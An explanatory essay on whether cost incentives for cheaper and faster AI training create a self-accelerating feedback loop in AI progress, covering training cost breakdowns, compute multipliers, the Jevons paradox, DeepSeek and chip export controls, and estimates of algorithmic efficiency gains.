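# Incentives for Cheaper and Faster AI Training, and Whether They Make AI Progress Self-Accelerating

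## The argument, and what training costs are made of

To train an AI model, a developer feeds it large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. The most capable models, called frontier models, take tens of thousands of specialised chips and several months to train, and the computing for one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore have a strong incentive to find methods that need fewer chips or less time, and they can use the money and chips they save to train better models. Some economists and AI researchers think this incentive may create a feedback loop that keeps speeding up AI progress. Others accept that the loop exists but doubt that it is strong enough to do this, or expect a shortage of chips, power, data or time to stop it.

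In one round of the loop, a developer might set aside $600 million of computing for its next model, and then one of its teams finds a way to reach the same quality with half as much. The company could train the planned model for $300 million and keep the rest. Instead, it spends the full $600 million on a larger model, which is as good as one that would have cost $1.2 billion by the old method. Customers pay more for this model, and the company uses the extra revenue to hire researchers and rent chips. The larger team then looks for the next saving. If the budget for the following model is $900 million, another halving would free $450 million, compared with $300 million the first time.

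That story takes several things for granted. Written out as premises, they are:

1. The more capable models are, the more an efficiency gain is worth.
2. The effort which that value attracts does find gains.
3. Developers put the savings into better models.
4. Better models bring in more money and more research effort.
5. The gain per round is large enough, and no slow-growing input holds it back.

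Any of these could turn out false. Researchers might find the easy savings early, then work ever harder for smaller ones. A developer might pass a saving on to customers instead of using it to improve its next model. For instance, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, which the company attributed to a lower price and improved efficiency. That saving was in the cost of using the model, not training it, and lower prices may well bring in enough new business to pay for research anyway.

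Better models can lead to more research effort (premise 4) in two ways. They can bring in money to fund research, and they now write code and run experiments for the companies that made them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat the models' own contribution to research as the core feedback loop and the money as a set of economic loops around it. They expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly.

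### Faster, steady or accelerating

People who accept the premises often slide between three conclusions:

- Progress is faster than it would be without the incentive.
- The loop keeps progress at a steady exponential rate, with the same percentage gain every year.
- The rate itself keeps rising, so that each year's percentage gain is larger than the last.

In an invented example, a developer's staff and chips stay constant, and its research halves the cost of training this year. With a weak loop, the cost might fall by a factor of 1.6 next year, then 1.4, then 1.2. Each year's savings still help the next year's research, so the cost falls further than if the developer had kept the savings, but progress fizzles out. With a balanced loop, the cost halves every year. With a stronger loop, it falls by a factor of 2, then 2.3, then 2.8. Cunningham and colleagues describe the balanced case as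 a knife edge, since progress slows with any weaker loop and accelerates with any stronger one.

Premises 1 to 4 imply only that AI progress is faster than it would otherwise be. Whether the loop can maintain a steady pace or increase it depends on premise 5.

Steady past progress is weak evidence that the loop can sustain itself. Developers have kept adding researchers and chips, and a fading loop that gets new inputs every year can produce the same curve as a balanced loop that gets none. Older industries seem to work this way. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress, from agriculture to semiconductors, has required an ever-increasing quantity of research effort. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows, continues at current rates or accelerates dramatically, and gives AI systems speeding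 up AI research as an example of what could cause the acceleration. If progress does continue at current rates, that alone will not show whether the loop could continue without new chips.

For this reason Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* strictly, as acceleration without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Chips are hard to classify because better AI models bring in revenue that a developer can spend on more chips. In their simpler models, Cunningham and colleagues hold chips fixed. In a fuller one, they let revenue pay for chips, which makes chips part of the feedback loop and requires a more complicated test. A developer whose progress speeds up because it buys more chips every year does not meet the strict definition.

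The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues object to "unquestionably", because the explosion may not happen if new ideas get harder to find or if some part of the loop hits a bottleneck.

### The terms

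*Compute* is the amount of computation that a task takes, and also the chips that supply it. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or *FLOP*. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.5 is one FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

A *training run* is the process of fitting one model's parameters. The final run produces the model the developer releases. Experimental runs test ideas beforehand, for example by training a model a hundredth of the size to see whether a new method helps. *Inference* is running a trained model, whether to answer a customer's question in a chatbot or to write code for the developer's own engineers.

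*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the needed compute halves. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, a 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency on this measure. A *compute multiplier* of k is an improvement that gives the same result as k times as much training compute, at no extra cost. The halving in the story above is a multiplier of 2.

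*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that uses twice the FLOP with methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. This definition assumes that better methods and more chips are interchangeable, which is doubtful for methods that help only in very large runs.

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If 1% more experimental compute yields 0.4% more research progress, the elasticity is 0.4. When the elasticity is the same at every scale, output is proportional to the input raised to the power of the elasticity, so doubling the compute in this example multiplies progress by 2^0.4, or about 1.3.

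The *elasticity of substitution* describes how easily one input can replace another. If chips become 10% dearer relative to researchers, and developers respond by using about 5% more researchers per chip, the elasticity of substitution is roughly 0.5. Below one, the scarcer input holds back the whole. Suppose that research output R depends on researchers L and experimental compute E, both starting at 1, in the standard formula for an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with equal weights:

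R = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

Ten times the researchers with the same compute gives an R of about 1.8. Adding more researchers brings R closer to 2 but never above it. With an elasticity of substitution of one and the same equal weights, R is the square root of L × E, so ten times the researchers gives about 3.2 and R has no ceiling. Much of the dispute over premise 5 is about which formula better describes AI research.

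### The bill for a frontier model

One can split the cost of developing a model by what the money buys (chips, electricity, staff) or by what those purchases are used for (experiments or the final run). Both splits cover the same money, so mixing them makes it easy to count something twice.

In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the cost of developing GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and other leading models, including experiments. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, research and development staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the staff share as around a third.

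Company accounts allow a rough check on whether that still holds. Epoch AI has compiled figures for two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year. Staff therefore made up 25% and 28% of combined spending on staff and research compute, and the staff figures probably include people who do no research. For Anthropic, press reports of its 2025 projections allow only an upper bound. Research compute took $4.1 billion and inference $2.7 billion, which left about $2.9 billion for everything else, so staff made up at most about 41% of spending on staff and research compute. A staff share of one third looks a little high for the Chinese companies and possible for Anthropic.

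The shares are useful because, under some assumptions, each one equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. A developer that spends its money well gets the same extra research from the last dollar spent on each input; otherwise it would move dollars from one to another. If a third of the budget pays for staff, then 1% more staff costs a third of a percent of the budget and adds as much research as raising the whole budget by a third of a percent. The elasticity of research effort to staff is therefore about one third. Cunningham and colleagues derive this for a developer that minimises its costs. If a developer misjudges the value of its inputs, its spending shares reflect only its beliefs about that value.

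Electricity is a small part of training costs, as Grok 4 shows. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which draws up to 700 watts. Switches and other equipment roughly double the draw, cooling and power conversion add a fifth, and actual use averages about three quarters of the peak, which gives 310 gigawatt-hours. At Epoch AI's assumed price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $25 million to $62 million, or 5–13% of a run that cost about $490 million. Cottier's estimate of electricity's share is lower, partly because the total includes staff costs. Cheaper electricity would barely change what a model costs, though finding enough of it in one place is a separate problem.

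Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. The figures rest on documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year was over, and on a guess that the company spread its research compute costs over two years. Without that guess, the total would be $4 billion and the final runs' share about 12%, so the share is small either way.

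OpenAI could have been unusual. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai. They took total spending from the listing documents and estimated the cost of final runs from what each company had published about its models.

| Developer | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
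| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, for its video model Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which Denain and Wu regard as a lower bound. They also note that these are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments because of failed jobs and debugging, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP performed than of the spending.

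If a new method halves the cost of final runs and does nothing else, a developer with OpenAI's 2024 budget saves about $250 million out of $5 billion, or 5%. The saving becomes large only if the method also makes experiments cheaper, which is plausible, since many experiments are themselves small training runs. Because most of the money goes into finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer could, as Denain and Wu observe, replicate the results for a fraction of the cost. That weakens the incentive in premise 1 for the company that makes the discovery. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such copying in the table, where followers should spend a higher share on final runs than OpenAI. MiniMax's share is higher, but Z.ai's is not, and three companies are too few to conclude much.

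Inference for the developer's own research is a newer part of the cost. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who found no data on how large the share is at any company. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 don't list this inference separately. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure, about 66%, went to training, research and internal use, compared with $2.38 billion for serving customers.

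The newest estimate of what a final training run alone costs is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts it at $500 million to $1 billion, assuming 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. Those assumptions do give about that range, from $540 million to just over $1 billion. This is a press estimate, though, and OpenAI's actual hourly cost could be quite different. The number of chips may also be a little low, since OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that the largest would pass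 $1 billion by 2027, which now looks about right. Developers' total spending is far larger. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Where a developer has published the FLOP count of a run but not its price, Denain and Wu convert one into the other:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

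Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that training actually achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the figure Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's H800. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, it needs 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Raising utilisation to 35% cuts the cost to $160 million without any new training method, and a cheaper rental contract lowers it further. Only a reduction in the number of FLOP counts as algorithmic efficiency. A developer gains from all three, but utilisation cannot pass 100%, so the savings from raising it run out after a few doublings at most.

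## Why better models make cheaper training more valuable

A compute multiplier saves more money on a larger training run. If a developer plans to spend B and finds a multiplier of k, it can train the same model for B/k, which saves

B(1 − 1/k)

A 1.2-fold efficiency gain therefore saves about $1.7 million on a $10 million training run and about $167 million on a $1 billion run. If finding the gain takes a team costing $5 million, a developer training one $10 million model would lose money, while a developer training one $1 billion model would save about 33 times what it spent on the team. Premise 1 (the more capable models are, the more an efficiency gain is worth) then holds as long as training budgets grow with capability, as they have so far.

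If the developer keeps spending B, as premise 3 assumes, it gets a model as good as one that would have cost kB with the old method. Since the developer could keep the saving instead, the formula gives the multiplier's minimum value. A developer will reinvest the saving in training only if it expects the better model to be worth more than the cash.

The best-known statement of premise 3 is in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers of three rough sizes. The table applies the formula to each size.

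| Multiplier | How often companies find one | Saved on a $10 million run | Saved on a $1 billion run | Old cost of the model that $1 billion now buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Frequently | $1.7 million | $167 million | $1.2 billion |
| 2 | Sometimes | $5 million | $500 million | $2 billion |
| 10 | Rarely | $9 million | $900 million | $10 billion |

Small gains in training efficiency compound. Four 1.2x gains multiply to a little more than 2x, and thirteen multiply to more than 10x, provided that no two of them remove the same waste.

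Amodei claimed that companies typically respond by spending more on training, and that the gains end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models", with only the company's finances as a limit. Whether this is right depends on how quickly a model's value rises with its capability. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Suppose that each extra percentage point earns the developer the same amount. Value then grows with the logarithm of effective compute, and a developer that spends S on training makes a profit of

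a × ln(kS) − S

where a is a constant. This is highest when S = a, whatever k is. The developer spends exactly what it would have spent without the multiplier, and the whole gain goes into a better model. If each further tenfold increase in effective compute is worth more than the last one, the developer spends more. If it is worth less, the developer cuts its spending and keeps part of the saving.

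For spending to rise, going from 40% to 60% of coding tasks has to be worth more than going from 20% to 40%. Amodei evidently thinks it is, and suggests that a tenfold increase in training spending may separate undergraduate from PhD skill. "Entirely" still looks too strong. By his own account, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks 15 months later at about a tenth of the price, so customers received a good part of the gains. He was also arguing that cheap Chinese models did not weaken the case for restricting chip exports, and that argument depends on efficiency gains not reducing demand for chips.

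### One model, many copies

One reason to expect rising value is that a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Epoch AI has worked out what follows from this. Let T be the compute spent on training a model and I the compute spent on running it. Twice as much inference compute runs twice as many copies, so output doubles. A developer can also trade one kind of compute for the other. For example, it can train a small model for longer than usual so that each answer costs less, or it can save on training and have the model generate many answers and pick the best. Suppose that dividing T by x leaves output unchanged if I rises by a factor of x^c. Output is then proportional to

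I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer that doubles both its training and inference compute gets four times the output.

A compute multiplier of k has the same effect as raising T by a factor of k, so every inference chip produces k^c times as much output. If c is 1, a multiplier of 1.2 gives a company that spends $100 million a year on inference as much extra output as another $20 million of chips would, and a company that spends $10 billion as much as another $2 billion would. The saving formula omits this benefit because it includes only training costs. A developer with many users may therefore value a multiplier more for its effect on inference than for its savings on training.

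The calculation assumes stable prices, but much more output could push them down. Developers can also trade training compute against inference compute only over a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that returns can still increase despite this limit if the developer scales both kinds of compute together and keeps their ratio within a fixed range. Increasing returns must eventually end, since no developer can produce an original token (a word fragment that a language model processes) for less than about one FLOP. Epoch AI therefore expects them to last for some number of doublings but does not say how many.

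The same formula produces accelerating growth in a hypothetical economy where AI systems manufacture chips and every new chip trains or runs more AI. Each time the stock of chips doubles, training compute doubles too, and the growth rate of the stock rises by a factor of 2^c. Epoch AI calls this a toy model. It has no other inputs, and its chips never wear out. It also doesn't meet the strict definition of self-sustaining acceleration, which holds the number of chips fixed.

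Competition also makes an efficiency gain more valuable, because a developer gets a lead over rivals that lack it. If efficiency rises about fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a multiplier of 1.2 gives a lead of about seven weeks, and a multiplier of 2 gives six months. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that a small advantage can bring outsized rewards in fields such as algorithmic trading and litigation, where the customer's aim is to beat an opponent. They also expect that when an efficiency gain first makes a new capability possible, only the largest spenders will be able to use it, and they may have a monopoly for a while.

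Such leads don't last. Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, came close to American models seven to ten months older. By the time DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, other Chinese developers were closing in on DeepSeek itself, according to Deccan Herald's *AI Model Release*. A short lead brings in less profit per discovery, which weakens the incentive to look for discoveries, but a developer that stops improving also loses its customers within months. For a company near the front, the second effect is probably stronger. A company far behind has less to lose and can wait for others to make the discoveries.

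### What economists know about incentives and invention

Premise 2 is that the effort this value attracts leads to gains. Economists have studied a version of that claim since 1932, when John Hicks proposed the theory of *induced innovation*. In his theory, when one input becomes expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. High wages encourage labour-saving machines, and costly chips should encourage training methods that need fewer of them.

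Hicks's theory appears to conflict with the saving formula, in which the reward is largest for developers that use the most chips. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* explains how both can be right. A *price effect* draws innovation towards scarce inputs, because what they produce sells for more. A *market size effect* draws it towards abundant inputs, because an invention can be applied to more units of them. The price effect is stronger when the elasticity of substitution between the inputs is below one, and the market size effect is stronger when it is above one.

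For AI, the price effect implies that developers short of chips will work hardest on efficiency, while the market size effect implies that developers with the most chips will. Both kinds of company do efficiency research, so we can't tell from that alone which effect is at work.

In the working paper *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (1999) studied how invention responds to energy prices, using American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 energy technologies, including solar power, heat pumps and waste heat recovery. Popp compared these technologies' share of all successful patent applications with energy prices, and used citations between patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to inventors at the time. A 10% rise in energy prices went with a rise of about 1.2% in that share in the same year and a further 4.5% in the next. Popp's published version of 2002 also concluded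 that both prices and the quality of existing knowledge had strong positive effects on innovation.

Popp's result suggests that inventors respond to incentives within a year or two. But Popp measured a share of patents, which could rise because inventors moved from other fields, even if the total number of inventions did not. Similarly, an AI developer that values efficiency more might move researchers to it from other work, such as improving data quality. Training costs would then fall faster, but overall progress might speed up much less.

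### DeepSeek and the export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. If Hicks was right, Chinese developers should have become unusually good at doing without them. DeepSeek is the usual example. In December 2024, DeepSeek (2024) reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. It also reported that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models at the time.

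The $5.576 million covers three stages. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, cost $5.328 million and took less than two months on 2,048 chips. Teaching the model to handle longer inputs cost $238,000, and final adjustments cost $10,000. DeepSeek said the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments". In ablation experiments, researchers remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that hundreds of experiments came before the final run. The total also excludes the cost of staff and of the earlier reasoning model whose abilities DeepSeek partly transferred to V3. R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, cost only $294,000 more to train on top of V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

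Amodei cited reports, which he warned might be untrue, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion. If they were true, the V3 run used about 4% of the company's chips for two months. People who compared the run's $6 million cost with the billions that American companies spend were comparing one run with whole research programmes.

Within those limits, the number is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) is an independent analysis that predicts training costs from a model's size and data. For a model like V3, it gives 2.9×10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI also finds about 3×10²⁴ FLOP plausible. It notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute and performed much worse, and attributes the difference to V3's better methods.

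DeepSeek's methods are the best evidence for induced innovation, because the effort went largely into working around the slow links between chips that resulted from American export rules. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links than the H100, to comply with those rules. Slow links are a particular problem for a *mixture-of-experts* model like V3, because the chips holding its many sub-networks have to exchange data constantly. V3 sends each token through only a few of these sub-networks, using 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek arranged the work so that most of the data exchange happened while the chips were busy calculating. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and are faster to process.

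*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) generalizes from this example, arguing that lack of access to the best chips gave Chinese developers a strong incentive to find efficient methods, and that much milder incentives could lead other companies to do the same. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those hit by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. This is weaker support, because chip companies also had to develop replacements for products they could no longer buy, which is different from learning to use fewer of them.

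Amodei disagreed, writing that the controls "were not the main factor" in DeepSeek's innovations. DeepSeek's reported chip count was within a factor of two or three of those of the large American companies, and Amodei attributed its success to talented engineers. V3 was also roughly on trend. If training to a given level gets four times cheaper each year, and V3 was about a factor of two behind the American models on the scaling curve, it should have cost about an eighth of what they had cost a year before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. An eighth of $40 million, for example, is $5 million, so the reported figure needs no special explanation. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also rejected the conclusion that the controls had backfired.

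How remarkable V3 looks depends a lot on the model it is compared with. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released about five months earlier, took 30.84 million chip-hours on the faster H100, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates its performance as comparable to V3's or worse. V3 needed about an eleventh of the chip-hours, while Amodei's trend predicts less than a twofold saving over five months. DeepSeek was therefore far ahead of Meta in training efficiency and about level with Anthropic, and both of those companies had plenty of chips. Because Anthropic reached similar efficiency without a shortage, the pattern fits Amodei's explanation better than a simple story about scarcity.

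More recent models are even weaker evidence about the effects of scarcity. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of Chinese models. Six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group contained numerical patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper chips. The patterns come from the step that sets a model's initial values, so they suggest but do not prove that Blackwell chips did the training. If they did, the export controls still make chips harder to get, but these companies are not a clean test of what developers do without the restricted chips.

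The case supports a modest version of the theory. The controls probably influenced which savings DeepSeek looked for, but it is unknown whether they made the company more efficient overall, because no one can observe how it would have done with unlimited chips.

### Does cheaper training cut spending?

After R1 came out, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Many investors reasoned that if developers could train good models with far fewer chips, they would buy fewer chips. If those investors were right, premise 3 would fail, because developers would not put the savings back into training.

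Others, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, replied by citing the *Jevons paradox*, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. William Stanley Jevons noticed in the nineteenth century that better steam engines made coal power cheaper, and that people then found so many new uses for it that Britain burned more coal.

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett agreed with Nadella's conclusion but not with the analogy. Most empirical studies of modern energy markets find that consumption falls when efficiency rises, because the extra demand offsets only part of the saving. More efficient irrigation and plumbing, however, have often increased water use, whereas better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved fuel. Barnett argued that no law determines which way a market will go, so one needs to know the elasticity of substitution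 between AI and everything else people buy.

If the elasticity is σ and the price of AI halves, spending on AI relative to other things changes by a factor of 2^(σ − 1). It rises by about 41% if σ is 1.5 and falls by about 29% if σ is 0.5. People buy more AI in both cases, but with the lower elasticity they don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price.

Barnett looked at computing for evidence. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold after inflation. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, so over that period cheaper computing led to more spending. The share then began to fall, and Barnett put it at about 0.6% in early 2025. Barnett suggests that the market became saturated, since a person who already has a smartphone gains little from a second one, however cheap.

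This history is the strongest case against premise 3. An analyst in 1995 could have cited more than three decades of data showing that cheaper computing raised spending, but would have been wrong within a few years to predict that this would continue. The comparable evidence for AI covers a shorter period. Barnett estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of pre-training performance had been falling about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. This rules out the claim that efficiency must reduce spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, since investors might have spent more anyway because they expected AI to become valuable.

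Barnett answers that AI differs from earlier computing because it could replace workers. Labour receives about 60% of GDP in the United States. If AI systems could do all human work, businesses would be willing to spend about as much on compute as they now spend on wages, a hundredfold increase in compute's share of GDP. If AI stayed at the level of a good chatbot, it would saturate its market, and efficiency gains would then mostly cut costs. Premise 3 therefore depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, as Barnett acknowledges. Since Barnett wrote, AI agents have moved well beyond chatbots, and spending on chips has kept rising.

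Pilz, Heim and Brown consider the same question for individual developers. In their model, greater efficiency has two effects. The *access effect* lets more developers reach a given level of performance by making it cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* lets a developer reach a higher level of performance on the same budget. If training becomes twice as efficient for everyone, a company with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $20 million, and a company with $1 billion can train one that used to cost $2 billion.

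Cheaper training is worth less to large developers when performance has a ceiling. Software could already recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better method for that task brings its owner almost nothing. Cheaper training then does little to improve large developers' models (the performance effect), but it still lets more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect), so smaller rivals catch up. This is the saturation case applied to a single market. Performance may already have reached its ceiling for some uses of AI, such as drafting routine emails, while remaining far from it for others, such as scientific research.

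The effect also depends on the kind of efficiency gain. Barnett argued that V3's main innovations should improve performance even in the largest runs, which gives big developers a reason to train at a larger scale than they had planned. ChinaTalk similarly argued that the gains that helped DeepSeek, a small company, would probably let others build more capable models. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mostly has an access effect because it brings cheaper models closer to the stronger one's level.

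DeepSeek, best known for cheap training, has since become a large buyer of compute, which fits Barnett's view. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu that draws on The Information, reports that the company spent about 11 billion yuan (roughly $1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026. It had spent about 1.2 billion yuan in the whole of 2025, so its monthly spending rose about 16-fold. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reported that the company had raised about another 100 billion yuan.

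Some of that money goes to serving customers, however, and some to training the larger model that DeepSeek built next. V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, according to Malay Mail's *China’s DeepSeek just made long-context AI cheaper* (2026). DeepSeek published no training cost for it. Hindustan Times' *Why DeepSeek’s new model has been met with a shrug* inferred from the missing figure, and from the 16-month gap since the previous model, that V4 was not cheap to build. DeepSeek also released a much smaller version with 284 billion parameters, and planned to charge between a tenth and a quarter of what American developers charge for comparable models. Premise 3 therefore has to allow for efficiency gains going into both larger models and lower prices.

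### Copying, buying chips and running out of ideas

A developer can't keep most of its discoveries to itself for long. DeepSeek publishes its methods and its models' weights. In 2026, an analyst quoted in Deccan Herald said that researchers across industry and academia had widely explored the same kinds of improvement. Even if a developer publishes nothing, rivals can try to copy its models through distillation. In April 2026, Malay Mail reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, had accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" to copy American AI. If rivals get much of the benefit of a discovery, its developer earns less than the discovery is worth to the industry, and developers will invest too little in finding the next one.

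Copying a method and distilling a model hurt a developer in different ways, though. A company that discovers a 1.2-fold gain still saves $167 million on its $1 billion run after everyone else has copied the method, but it loses its lead and whatever part of the saving competition forces it to pass on to customers. Distillation doesn't reveal the training method, but it produces a cheaper competitor to the finished model, which threatens the revenue that premise 4 relies on. In the longer, 2023 version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to widen their advantage through proprietary methods and faster-growing budgets, and expect any weights a leader releases to work against this. Copying also helps the loop as a whole, because one company's discovery improves every other company's next model. So each developer's incentive is weaker than the value formula suggests, but the industry's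 combined loop may be stronger than any one company's.

Buying more chips might also be cheaper than paying for research. *AI Cap-and-Trade* criticises AI development for favouring growth over efficiency. The gap in buying power between developers is large. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. To get 20% more effective compute for a $1 billion run, a developer can spend another $200 million on chips or fund the hypothetical $5 million project, which pays for itself if it has better than a 3% chance of success. For a $10 million run, the same gain takes only $2 million of chips, so the project isn't worth doing even if success is certain.

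Real projects cost more than that, because finding efficiency gains takes experiments, and experiments take chips. Still, spending on chips raises the return on efficiency research, and efficiency research raises the return on chips. If a company doubles its chips, each later efficiency gain adds twice as much effective compute. This is the market size effect again, and it suggests that the biggest buyers of chips also have the strongest reason to do efficiency research. Companies that can't buy chips have fewer alternatives to that research, but they also have smaller training runs on which to recover its cost.

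The harder objection is that a large reward does not create ideas. In Popp's energy data, American inventors filed 36 successful applications for solar energy patents in 1973, the year of the first oil crisis, and 367 in 1977. By 1981, the number had dropped to 208, even though energy prices had kept rising and peaked that year. Popp attributed part of this early decline to diminishing returns, since later patents in most of the energy fields studied were less useful to the inventors who followed. In an average year, changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge moved patenting by 6.8%, compared with 3.4% for price changes.

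The supply of researchers also matters. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden studied how inventors of clean electricity technology responded to changes in natural gas prices. Most of the extra invention came from people already working in the field, and newcomers contributed a smaller share of it than they usually do. If AI efficiency research is similar, bigger rewards will at first lead the same few experts to work harder or be paid more.

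Energy research did not decline in every field, however. Popp found that returns to research on fuel cells and the continuous casting of metal had been low in the 1970s until new discoveries made the research promising again. AI has had at least one such renewal. In 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, to train models that reason step by step. Amodei described it in January 2025 as a new scaling curve on which spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains. A developer cannot predict when the next renewal will come from the size of the payoff or the history of energy patents.

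## How fast training to a given level is getting cheaper

Premise 2 is that research effort finds efficiency gains. Over the past decade it has, but researchers disagree about how fast. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, reports estimates that the compute needed to reach the same capabilities falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Two years after a $1 billion training run, a developer could match its capabilities for about $110 million at the slowest of these rates, or less than $300,000 at the fastest. Researchers disagree partly because the data are poor and partly because they measure different things and call all of them algorithmic progress.

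### Two ways to measure it

The simpler way is to fix a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, as the fixed level. They re-implemented later models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

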